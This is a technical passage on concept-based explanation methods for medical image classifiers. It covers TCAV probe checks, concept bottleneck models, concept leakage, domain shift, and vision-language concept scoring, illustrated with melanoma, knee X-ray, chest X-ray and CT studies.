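Spatial dependence is useful if the researcher creates it on purpose. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while those for the same concepts on the right often scored no higher than random vectors. The test showed that the network had learned that position mattered. A preliminary experiment with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, found a similar but weaker effect.

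### The melanoma network

Nicolson and colleagues then applied their checks to a medical example, modelled on a 2023 skin-cancer study by Yan and colleagues that had used concept vectors from a single layer. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma in a public collection of skin images, and it reached an AUC of 0.91. The concept examples came from derm7pt, a set of dermoscopy images that experts have labelled with the signs on the seven-point checklist. The label for streaks, for example, can be "regular", "irregular" or "absent".

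The researchers also labelled rulers, dark corners left by a round aperture, and dark borders as possible confounders, which are features a model may use in place of the disease. They used 70 images per concept and trained each vector 30 times with different negatives (examples without the concept).

With random images as negatives, the probes for the medical signs were only 50–65% accurate. Nicolson points out that random negatives work only if the concept is rare. The checklist signs are common in derm7pt, so many of the random images contained the sign. Using images labelled "absent" instead raised accuracy to 60–75%. The probes for the confounders reached 80–90%, perhaps because a ruler is easier to recognise than irregular streaks.

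The new negatives created another problem. Regular and irregular streaks are opposites, so their vectors should not be especially similar. With "absent" negatives, however, opposites were often more similar to each other than to any other sign:

| Regular and irregular form of | Similarity, random negatives | Similarity, "absent" negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Blood vessels | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Pigmentation | 0.00 | 0.10 |
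| Dots and globules | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Streaks | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Pigment network | −0.01 | 0.13 |

These similarities are not as small as they look, since even repeated vectors for the same sign had a similarity of only 0.27 to 0.43. Nicolson and colleagues suspect the shared negative examples caused this. If both vessel vectors point away from the same images without vessels, each partly represents "vessels are visible". They concluded that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful TCAV scores.

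Yet with both kinds of negatives, the irregular signs raised the melanoma score, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the results agreed across layers. Agreement with medical knowledge is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents the right concept. Many directions loosely associated with malignancy could raise the melanoma score.

The vectors for the confounders were better, but the spatial plots showed that the dark-border vector responded mainly to the top of the image. The researchers retrained the vectors on randomly flipped images, which improved their accuracy and produced significant scores at more layers. They found weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners. Rulers appeared to raise the melanoma score at one layer and lower it at a later one. The probes at the two layers were almost equally accurate, so there was no good reason to trust one result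 over the other.

Based on these results, Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and plotting the spatial norms. They reviewed earlier papers in medical imaging and computer vision and found that almost none had run any of these checks, and the few exceptions had only tested more than one layer. They think the skin-lesion study by Lucieri and colleagues is among those that would have benefited from all three.

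### The choice of probe dataset

Changing only the negative examples altered the melanoma vectors. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network that recognised scenes such as bedrooms and corn fields, and replaced the whole probe dataset without changing the network. The probe images came from ADE20k and Pascal, two public collections of photographs with labelled objects.

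They trained vectors for 32 concepts on each collection. The probes worked well, with average AUCs of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the average similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1. The two vectors for "rock" had a similarity of −0.02, so their directions were almost unrelated. Even when a probe works well, another researcher's probe for the same concept may find a different direction.

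Other explanation methods were just as sensitive to the choice of dataset. One method, which predicts the network's answer from the objects in the picture, explained "hockey arena" by a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard when it used ADE20k, but by "plaything" and "road" when it used Pascal. It also listed "dog" among the main concepts for corn fields, but only with Pascal, where dogs appear in 12% of the images, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k.

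Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data. Medical researchers often cannot follow this advice because labelled examples are scarce. Graziani and colleagues, for instance, tested a network for lymph-node slides with concepts from breast tissue. Nuclei from lymph nodes might have given different results.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also question explanations that use concepts harder to learn than the answer they are supposed to explain. One explanation for "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all of which were harder for probes to recognise than the bathroom itself. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it probably doesn't reach its answer by first finding a toilet. They therefore argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn, although this doesn't guarantee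 that the explanations are correct.

An explanation can also contain too many concepts for people to use. In a study with 125 online workers, participants recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in an image when the explanation had 8 concepts, but 57% when it had 32. Most wanted no more than 32. Even with 8 concepts, they predicted the network's answer correctly 65% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw example images instead. Results varied widely between people. The study didn't test doctors, who might cope better with familiar terms.

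### Auditing concepts from the outside

All the checks on vectors require access to the network's activations. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that needs only the concepts a system reports. The audit hides parts of an image and measures how the system's confidence in each concept changes. If a system reports blood vessels, hiding the vessels should reduce its confidence in that concept, and hiding something else should have little effect.

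The researchers used 40 photographs of the retina from four public collections. They divided each photograph into about seven regions and made 50 versions of it with different regions blacked out. Two systems then reported on lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. MedSAM outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL is a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. For each concept, the researchers fitted a simpler model, called a surrogate, to predict how confidence changed depending on which regions were hidden. The surrogate shows which regions affected confidence most.

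ConceptSMILE assesses whether those regions contain the right evidence, how well the surrogate predicts the system's responses, and whether the results stay the same in repeated runs or after someone adds an irrelevant mark. It also measures faithfulness, here the correlation between how much of a concept's evidence is hidden and how much the confidence changes. The results differed by concept as well as by system:

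| System | Concept | Correlation across the four collections | Collections with a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM | Lesions | 0.41–0.62 | 2 |
| MedSAM | Blood vessels | 0.13–0.50 | 0 |
| MedSAM | Optic disc | 0.31–0.49 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Lesions | 0.18–0.45 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Blood vessels | 0.58–0.71 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Optic disc | 0.17–0.38 | 0 |

Irrelevant marks had similarly uneven effects. After the researchers added an NHS logo, MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc barely changed in three of the four collections, but its explanations for blood vessels changed a lot. Mollapour and colleagues conclude that each concept needs its own audit, and the results support this.

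The surrogate accounted for 85% of the variation in MedSAM's responses and 51% in Qwen2.5-VL's, but a surrogate can accurately predict responses that are wrong. For MedSAM's lesions, the ranking of regions by importance had an AUC below 0.5 in all four collections, which is worse than chance. The researchers note that lesions are small and varied, but this alone would not explain a worse-than-chance result. Seven regions may be too coarse for such small targets.

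Neither system made a diagnosis in this study. The audit can show whether a reported concept depends on the right part of the image, but it cannot show whether a diagnostic model would use that concept.

### A failed test or a failed measurement

A probe can be inaccurate partly because of how the concept was measured. In the melanoma experiment, the probes became more accurate when the researchers changed the negatives, although the network stayed the same, so at least part of the original failure was in the measurement. The usual interpretation of an inaccurate probe, that the network has not learned the concept well enough, can therefore be wrong. *FastCAV* (2025), which presents a faster way to compute concept vectors, gives this interpretation.

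A model fails a concept test if a vector that accurately represents the concept shows that the model relies on something it should ignore, such as a ruler, or is insensitive to something it should use. Different training data or a different model may fix this. The measurement itself fails if the vector does not represent the named concept, which calls for better probe images or another way of representing the concept. Until that is fixed, neither a high score nor a low one is informative about the model. A clinic that mistakes a failed measurement for a failed model may reject a good model. It may also accept a bad model if a poor vector happens to give the expected score, since nobody is likely to question that result.

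### The order of the checks

A practitioner should check the vector before looking at any TCAV scores, so that a welcome result cannot influence the choice of images or layers.

1. **Choose the probe images.** Take them from the same kind of source as the model's training data, and vary the position of the concept unless position is part of its meaning. Make sure that the negatives really lack the concept. Write down which concepts should be similar, which should be opposites and which the model should ignore.
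2. **Test the probes.** Measure their accuracy on held-out images at several layers and compare it with probes trained on random labels. If a probe does badly, try other negatives or more examples before concluding that the model has not learned the concept.
3. **Compare the vectors.** Calculate the similarities between concepts, and between repeated vectors for the same concept. If opposites resemble each other, go back to the probe images.
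4. **Plot the spatial norms.** If the plot has an unexpected bright patch, flip or move the probe images and train the vectors again.
5. **Calculate the TCAV scores.** Use several layers, but leave out any that no non-linear function follows. Compare the scores with those of random vectors and of findings that should have no effect. If the layers disagree about the direction of the effect, report the result as inconclusive.
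6. **Separate concepts that still overlap.** Test the model on images that contain one concept without the other, such as a benign lesion with a ruler and a melanoma without one. If no such images exist, edit the ruler out of a photograph and see whether the diagnosis changes.

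## Models that must decide through clinical concepts

Researchers running a concept test must search a trained network for the concept, and the vector they find may represent something else. A concept bottleneck model avoids this search because its designers give each concept a fixed place in the network before training. Models of this kind recognised faces and animals as early as 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tried it on knee X-rays.

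### Two stages and a correction

The model has two parts. The first, *g*, takes an input *x*, such as an X-ray, and predicts a value for each named concept, giving *c* = *g*(*x*). The second, *f*, computes the answer *y* = *f*(*c*) from those values. The list of concept values is called the bottleneck because *f* receives no other information about the image. Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into such a model by shrinking one layer to one number per concept and penalizing wrong concept values during training. The training images need labels for both the concepts and the answer, but new images need no labels.

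Suppose an invented model scores the severity of arthritis from bone spurs (*c*₁), narrowing of the joint space (*c*₂) and calcification (*c*₃):

score = 0.8*c*₁ + 1.2*c*₂ + 0.5*c*₃

For one X-ray, *g* predicts (0.9, 0.2, 0.5). The score is 0.72 + 0.24 + 0.25 = 1.21. A radiologist looks at the image, sees that the joint space is clearly narrowed, and changes *c*₂ from 0.2 to 1. The score becomes 0.72 + 1.20 + 0.25 = 2.17. She has corrected the model without retraining it, and she can trace the whole increase of 0.96 to the one value she changed.

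Koh and colleagues call this a test-time intervention and point out that a probe on an ordinary network offers no equivalent. Even if a probe finds a direction that predicts "narrow joint space" well, it is unclear how to edit the activation so that only this concept changes.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Let *L*c measure the error in the concept values and *L*y the error in the answer. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes, with each sum running over all the training images:

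| Scheme | What training minimises | What *f* learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σ *L*c(*g*(*x*), *c*) for *g*, and separately Σ *L*y(*f*(*c*), *y*) for *f* | True concept values |
| Sequential | First Σ *L*c(*g*(*x*), *c*), then, with *g* fixed, Σ *L*y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) | Predicted concept values |
| Joint | Σ [*L*y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ *L*c(*g*(*x*), *c*)] | Predicted values, which training also adjusts to suit the answer |

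In the independent scheme, *f* receives no mistaken concept values until someone uses the model. In the sequential scheme, *f* can learn to allow for the typical mistakes of *g*. Joint training also lets *g* change its concept values if that improves the answer. λ sets how much the concepts count in joint training. If it is very large, joint training approaches the sequential scheme, and if it is close to zero, the result is an ordinary network whose concept values may mean nothing.

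### The knee X-ray experiment

The data were 36,369 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people at risk of knee arthritis. Radiologists had given each knee a Kellgren-Lawrence grade. Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest grades, so their scale ran from 0 to 3. Radiologists had also rated ten of the signs used in grading, such as calcification, and these served as the concepts.

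The researchers measured error as the root mean square error, which is in the units of the scale, so that 0.4 means a typical miss of a little under half a grade:

| Model | Error in the grade | Average error in the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (with probes) |

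The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy here, and it predicted the concepts more accurately than probes could recover them from the ordinary network. The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. But knee grading suits the method unusually well, because the ten concepts almost determine the grade. In a second test, with photographs of 200 bird species and 112 concepts such as wing colour, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two models about 24%.

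To simulate a radiologist's corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concept values with the true ones from the dataset, starting with a concept they had chosen using separate data. Replacing two values per knee reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent model did best, as one would expect, since its second part had learned from true values. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same collection of X-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). Their independent model had an error of 0.44 with predicted concepts and 0.16 with all ten true values, so most of its error came from misreading the image rather than from combining the concepts wrongly.

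Gains are likely to be smaller in a real clinic, because the "true" values are one radiologist's readings in most cases and no person decided which values to correct. *ClinNet* (2026), which presents another knee-grading system, notes that radiologists often disagree about the grade, especially in early disease. Koh and colleagues say that only careful studies with people could show that a radiologist and a model do better together than either alone.

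In the knee results, corrections helped less when *f* was a plain weighted sum, as in the invented example, than when it was a small neural network. Koh and colleagues could not explain the difference. On the same task, supplying true concept values to a joint model with λ = 0.01 slightly increased its error, which suggests that the model's concept values had come to carry something besides the concepts.

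### How a concept value carries a second message

Consider a toy model that has to grade knees through a single concept, "bone spur", although the grade also depends on the joint space. It counts any value above 0.5 as "spur present". During joint training, *g* settles on 0.1 for knees without a spur, 0.7 for knees with a spur and a normal joint space, and 0.9 for knees with a spur and a narrow joint space. The second part computes

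grade = 10*c* − 6

and treats negative results as 0. The three kinds of knee get grades 0, 1 and 3, and let us say that all of these are right. The model also identifies every spur correctly. Yet the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 has nothing to do with spurs.

A radiologist looks at a knee with a spur value of 0.7, agrees that there is a spur, and sets the value to 1 to confirm it. The model's grade jumps from 1 to 4, which is badly wrong even though the radiologist was right about the spur. This is an example of leakage, in which a concept's value carries information other than the named concept and the model's answer depends on that extra information.

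Margeloiu and colleagues found that real models leak when they have the chance. They trained knee models with only one of the ten concepts at a time and compared them with a predictor that received the true value of that concept and nothing else:

| Model | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor with true values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
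| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

A joint model with one concept was nearly as accurate as one with ten, and far more accurate than the true value of that concept allows. The number labelled "bone spur" must therefore have carried much of the model's own estimate of the grade. But one concept is an extreme case. A joint model with ten concepts needs less of this extra information to predict the grade, and the joint knee model of Koh and colleagues did respond well to corrections. The experiment shows that joint training rewards leakage, but it can't show how much a particular ten-concept model leaks.

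Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only safe scheme. A few weeks later, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that separating the two parts by training them sequentially isn't enough. They used two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every remaining image. They trained *g* first, without reference to the final task, and then trained *f* to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. *f* should have done no better than chance, but it was right 69% of the time.

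This happens because a probability also encodes how close an image comes to the concept's boundary. A 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so its predicted probability of being a 4 is slightly higher, though still low. Across many images, these small differences give *f* a rough description of the digit's shape. Nobody trained *g* to provide that description, which comes with any concept value that can take more than two levels.

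Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that even if a model's predicted value for "increased tremor" predicts Parkinson's disease very well, this is not evidence that tremor and Parkinson's are correlated in the data, because the value may contain information about more than tremor.

### Measuring leakage

Leakage need not reduce the accuracy of either the concepts or the answer, so the usual test results can be excellent even when it occurs. Recent measures compare the information in a predicted concept with the information in the true one, in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

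In the toy model above, suppose half of the knees have grade 0, a quarter have grade 1 and a quarter have grade 3. Knowing whether a knee has a spur separates the grade 0 knees from the rest, which gives 1 bit of information about the grade. The leaky values 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 identify the grade exactly, which gives 1.5 bits, so half a bit has leaked.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) bases two scores on such differences. The concepts-task score measures extra information about the answer, and the interconcept score measures extra information about other concepts. The paper illustrates both with an artificial task in which the answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. Even with λ = 1, the predicted values for the first concept formed groups that depended on the second concept and the answer. With λ = 0.01,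 these values resembled the answer more than the first concept itself. Parisini and colleagues report that their scores predict much better than earlier measures how well different models respond to corrections. Besides a low λ, the main causes of leakage they name are concept values that can hold too much information, a missing concept, and a final part of the wrong form for the task.

There is no agreed standard for measuring leakage yet. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose another information measure. They tested it mainly on artificial data and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it.

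A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both of Parisini's scores to four designs, with one training run each. The plain bottleneck had a concepts-task score of 0.052, while a model called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM's score looks almost perfect, but it is low because the model predicts the answer from the image without using its concepts, so no information leaks through them. A leakage score therefore needs to be paired with a correction test, which checks that changing a concept changes the answer.

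### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before it reaches *f*. The values 0.7 and 0.9 both become 1, so the difference between them can no longer carry extra information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested such hard concepts on artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the answer. A model with soft values still reached high accuracy, which could only come from leakage. With hard values, accuracy fell, as it should, to about 0.5, the level of guessing.

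Rounding also discards uncertainty, so a bone spur that *g* barely detects counts the same as an obvious one. Hard values do not entirely remove the problem when there are many of them. Ten yes-or-no values allow 1,024 combinations, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless hard concepts captured more about the digit images than one might expect.

Another remedy is a side channel, a second path from the image to the answer that carries whatever the concepts miss. It is meant to keep this extra information out of the named concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists several such designs. Koh and colleagues had already noted that the side channel may also carry the named concepts. A radiologist who sets "bone spur" to 0 would then change one copy of the information and leave the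 other in the side channel.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested a version of this with three unrelated concepts and an answer that is "yes" if at least two of them are present. They labelled only two of the concepts and gave the model an extra unlabelled value for the third. The extra value did not reliably represent the missing concept, and sometimes it contained parts of the other two.

Concept embeddings, a third remedy, replace each single value with a list of numbers. As Parisini and colleagues describe the method, *g* produces two lists for every concept, *v*⁺ for "present" and *v*⁻ for "absent", and also a probability *p* that the concept is present. The second part receives the mixture

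*p* *v*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *v*⁻

A correction sets *p* to 1 or 0, which selects one of the lists. During training, the researchers make such corrections at random so that *f* learns to respond to them. These models are often as accurate as ordinary networks. But *g* computes both lists afresh for each image, so they can hold a lot of information besides the concept, and a correction does not remove it. In the *Measuring What Matters* comparison, concept embeddings had a concepts-task score of 0.098, nearly twice that of the plain bottleneck. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also argues that embeddings may be harder to interpret than the plain bottlenecks they were meant to improve.

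Hu, Lai and colleagues acknowledge in *Towards Multi-dimensional Explanation Alignment for Medical Classification* that embeddings raise accuracy but weaken interpretability. To compensate, their model also produces logical rules, such as that a lung scan shows COVID-19 if it has ground-glass opacities (hazy patches) and no lobar consolidation. However, the final prediction uses both the embeddings and features taken directly from the image, so the rule shows a doctor only part of what the prediction depends on.

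### When the list of concepts is incomplete

In the experiment with three unrelated concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues also trained a model with values for only two of them. A predictor given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, while the jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of the model's two concept values carried enough information about the missing concept to predict it with an AUC of about 0.75.

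Parisini and colleagues describe how this could affect cancer treatment. A model predicts concepts such as tumour grade from biopsy images, then uses them to recommend a treatment. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If the images contain any hint of spread, the model may learn to encode it in the value for tumour grade. A pathologist who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's estimate of spread too.

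*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against forbidding leakage and accepting the resulting loss of accuracy. Concept lists in practice are nearly always incomplete, he says, and people will not use a model that is much less accurate than an ordinary network. He calls leakage benign if it supplies information that the named concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage benign leakage, he adds a term to the training loss for the error that remains when all the true concept values are filled in.

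He trained a bird model on a reduced list of 22 concepts, with a side channel of 500 unlabelled numbers, and compared it with an independent bottleneck:

| | Side channel with the added loss | Independent bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept accuracy (AUC) | 0.937 | 0.939 |
| Top five inputs shared with an independent bottleneck | 4.31 | 4.45 (with a second one) |

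The last row compares the five inputs with the largest final-layer weights for each species. Without the added loss, the overlap was only 2.01. Corrections also improved the side-channel model more than the independent one. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that leakage doesn't have to make a model harder to correct, and the experiment supports this conclusion.

Espinosa Zarlenga's claim that the model is as interpretable as the independent one is less convincing. The five largest weights may belong to named concepts while hundreds of small weights on unlabelled numbers add up to more. Those numbers must matter a good deal, since the side channel is the main difference between the models that score 48% and 73%. He answers that a partial explanation is still useful, and that an incomplete list of concepts can't explain everything anyway. This is reasonable for birds, but in medicine a ruler beside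 a mole or a hospital's scanner settings could affect the prediction through the unexplained part, and he leaves such shortcuts aside as a problem of neural networks in general.

### The same concept in another hospital

A bottleneck can protect a model against some changes in its input. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and, for training, gave each species its own background, such as a forest path. They then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2% of the birds, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary network. Because several species share each concept, the concept appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the model was less likely to associate it with any one of them.

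This protection fails if the concept itself looks different. A different laboratory stain changes the colour of every cell, and *g* may then misread "dark nucleus" throughout. He, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this a concept-level shift in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*. They studied it on images of skin and white blood cells from different sources.

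Fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on images from the new hospital, can let its concept values drift, because the new images usually come with a diagnosis but no concept labels. Training on them amounts to joint training with λ = 0, which doesn't constrain the concept values. He and colleagues instead propose leaving the model's weights unchanged. They use as few as four new images per class to identify concepts whose values have become erratic, then switch off the misleading ones and amplify useful ones that respond too weakly.

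The paper's published peer reviews and the researchers' reply include F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive calls that are right (precision) with the share of true cases it finds (recall), on a scale up to 100. On one new collection of blood cells, fine-tuning reached 75.83 and the proposed method only 22.93. A reviewer considered 22.93 too low to be of practical value. The researchers replied that fine-tuning had reduced performance on the original data from 99.65 to 69.92. When they also corrected concepts step by step in the skin models, the fine-tuned models improved little or got worse, while the others improved.

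A model that scores 22.93 is no use in the new laboratory, however well its concepts have been preserved. But the fine-tuned skin models no longer responded properly to their own concepts, so a doctor could not rely on their explanations. The correction test could not cover the blood cells, because only the skin data had concept labels from both sources. A hospital that adopts a bottleneck model from elsewhere would benefit from labelling the concepts on a sample of its own images and checking *g* on them before trusting the diagnosis or the explanation.

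### Concepts from a radiologist or from the data

Expert labels are the main expense of a bottleneck model, and some researchers let the model find its own concepts instead. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) compared the two approaches on 35,893 chest X-rays with written reports from a public collection. Each X-ray showed either a healthy chest or one of five conditions, including lung cancer, pneumonia and fluid around the lungs.

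For the researchers' own model, XpertXAI, a radiologist spent about 20 minutes listing phrases that doctors use for each condition. The researchers grouped these phrases into 17 concepts, five of which concern lung cancer: mass, nodule, irregular hilum (the region where the airways and vessels enter the lung), adenopathy (swollen lymph nodes) and irregular lung tissue. Software then searched the reports for the phrases, skipping negative mentions, so nobody had to label the images one by one. The researchers trained the model's two parts separately and used a decision tree for the second. The rival method, XCBs, learns its concepts from the images and reports without expert guidance.

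| Model | Concepts: precision | Concepts: recall | Diagnosis: precision | Diagnosis: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI (decision tree) | 0.772 | 0.882 | 0.832 | 0.892 |
| XCBs | 0.588 | 0.854 | 0.821 | 0.766 |
| Ordinary network | – | – | 0.555 | 0.731 |

The paper also reports F1 scores, but several are too high to be consistent with the precision and recall listed beside them, so comparing precision and recall is safer.

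A radiologist with more than ten years' experience then scored the explanations for 60 X-rays, 40 with cancer and 20 healthy, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). XpertXAI scored 3 on all the healthy images and most of the cancers. XCBs often scored 2 or 3 on cancers but tended to report nonexistent findings on healthy images. For one patient with a mass at the hilum, XpertXAI gave "mass" and "irregular hilum", while XCBs found the mass but also reported a consolidation that did not exist. Heat maps for the ordinary network mostly scored 0.

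These results favour the expert's concepts, with some caveats. The concept test used the same phrase list that supplied XpertXAI's training labels, which gives XpertXAI an advantage over a model not trained on that list. XCBs also had to predict five concepts per image, while XpertXAI had to predict only two, and predicting more tends to lower precision. In diagnosis, the second part of the model mattered as much as the source of the concepts. When a small neural network replaced the decision tree, XpertXAI's precision fell to 0.722 and its recall to 0.639, both below XCBs.

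The explanations are less informative than the scores suggest. XpertXAI displays the two concepts with the highest predicted values, which are not necessarily the ones that determined the decision tree's answer. Some concepts also nearly repeat the diagnosis. The only concept for cardiomegaly, the medical term for an enlarged heart, is "enlarged heart." But the tree probably limits leakage. It learned from zeros and ones, and such trees normally split halfway between them, so predicted values of 0.7 and 0.9 would have the same effect.

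### What a correction shows

When the radiologist in the invented example changed *c*₂ from 0.2 to 1, she bypassed *g*. The resulting rise in the output from 1.21 to 2.17 shows how *f* uses the value labelled "joint space narrowing". This is more direct evidence of use than a TCAV score, which estimates the effect of a tiny step, because the radiologist changed the value itself and saw the new output.

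The rise does not show how *g* computes its value for joint space. It might use the joint, the patient's apparent age or a mark on the film, and *f* would respond in the same way. Margeloiu and colleagues drew heat maps for the concept values of their bird models. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg, whether the models were trained independently or jointly. They caution that the heat maps may be at fault. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) adds that several concepts often share nearly the same map, so seeing only one plausible map can give false confidence. Sinha and Zhang describe a more direct test, in which researchers covered the part of a picture that contained a concept. The models still predicted some concepts that were completely hidden.

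A correction also does not reveal what causes a disease. Koh and colleagues stress that they change a concept's value inside the model, not anything in the patient. Their example is swelling that is common in people with knee arthritis but does not cause it. A bottleneck model could use swelling to predict the arthritis grade, and correcting a wrong value for swelling would improve the prediction, but reducing the swelling in the patient's knee would not change the arthritis.

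## Getting concepts without expert labels for every image

A concept bottleneck model needs training images with concept labels, which experts usually have to supply. Rafferty and colleagues avoided most of this work by searching radiology reports for key phrases, but this requires a report for every training image. A vision-language model can instead score an image against almost any phrase, even if nobody has described the image.

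### One space for images and words

The vision-language models in this section have two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length, so images and texts become points in the same space. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) is the best-known example. BiomedCLIP is a medical version trained on about 15 million image-text pairs from the scientific literature.

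During training, the model calculates the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption or report, and between the image and the texts of other images. The loss for one image is

loss = −log [ exp(*s*₁/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/τ) ]

Here *s*₁ is the similarity between the image and its own text, the sum runs over all the texts in the comparison, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity count. Suppose an X-ray has a similarity of 0.8 to its own report, which mentions a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and similarities of 0.2 and 0.1 to two other reports. With τ = 0.5, the fraction in brackets is 4.95 ÷ (4.95 + 1.49 + 1.22), or about 0.65, and the loss is 0.44. Training adjusts both networks to bring the fraction closer to 1. Over many pairs, the networks learn to give images with an effusion a higher similarity to texts that mention one, because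 this helps match each image to its own text.

A user can then enter "pleural effusion" and measure its similarity to an X-ray that has no report. A single similarity is hard to interpret, since any chest X-ray will be fairly close to any phrase about chests. In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) therefore compare each scan with two phrases, one for the presence of the finding and one for its absence. If the scan is closer to the first phrase than most other scans are, it probably shows the finding.

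Wu and colleagues trained such a model on CT scans and reports from 38,317 patients. On new patients from one of the training sources, it reached an average AUC of 0.749 over 18 chest findings, so it ranked a scan without a finding above a scan with it about a quarter of the time. On patients from another health system, the averages were 0.689 for chest findings and 0.683 for abdominal ones. The reference labels there also came from reports. The score worked best for widespread changes. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the AUC was 0.86, and the score rose with the volume experts had outlined (correlation 0.58). For small lung nodules, that correlation was only 0.17. Labels of this quality may be good enough to find patterns across thousands of scans, but they are too unreliable to describe a single patient.

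### Auditing data and models with words

MONET, a dermatology model that Chanwoo Kim and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, is an early large example. *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* reports that MONET was trained on 105,550 image-text pairs from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and from textbooks. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, dermatologists checked MONET's concept labels, which were at least as accurate as those of models trained on expert-labelled clinical images. The researchers then used the labels to build interpretable models and to look for faults in datasets and existing classifiers. Looking for a shortcut, such as a classifier's reliance on rulers in images, takes much less work when a search phrase can replace a set of labelled ruler images.

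Wu and colleagues carried out such an audit in their CT study. They extracted 376,194 distinct observations from the training reports and turned each one into a direction in a text space. They represented each scan as the sum of these directions, weighted by the scan's similarity to each observation. They then trained a probe for each of 221 diagnoses in patients' health records and looked for the observation whose direction best matched each probe.

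Only 97 different observations ranked first across the 221 diagnoses. One phrase about calcium deposits in the aorta and the coronary arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression, none of which is a disease of the arteries. Calcification becomes more common with age, so the probes may have used it as a sign of age or general ill health. Readers could not have detected this from the probes' average accuracy.

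For 86 diagnoses, Wu and colleagues restricted the observations to those that clinicians considered relevant. The average AUC was 0.751, compared with 0.741 before the restriction, so the probes could reach this accuracy without the irrelevant observations. Age may still affect the predictions, because a score for a relevant finding can also carry information about age, as with leakage in a bottleneck model.

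### Making concept vectors from text

A hospital may already have a classifier that was never trained on text. Its activations are in a different space from the vision-language model's, often with a different number of dimensions. To connect the two, researchers show both models the same images and fit a linear map, a table of weights that turns one model's activations into an approximation of the other's.

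Nicolson uses this approach in a method called TextCAVs, which makes concept vectors from words. He trains one map, *h*, from the vision-language model to the classifier, and another, *g*, in the opposite direction. If *a* is the classifier's activation for an image and *e* is the vision-language model's list of numbers for the same image, the first part of the loss is

‖*h*(*e*) − *a*‖² + ‖*g*(*a*) − *e*‖²

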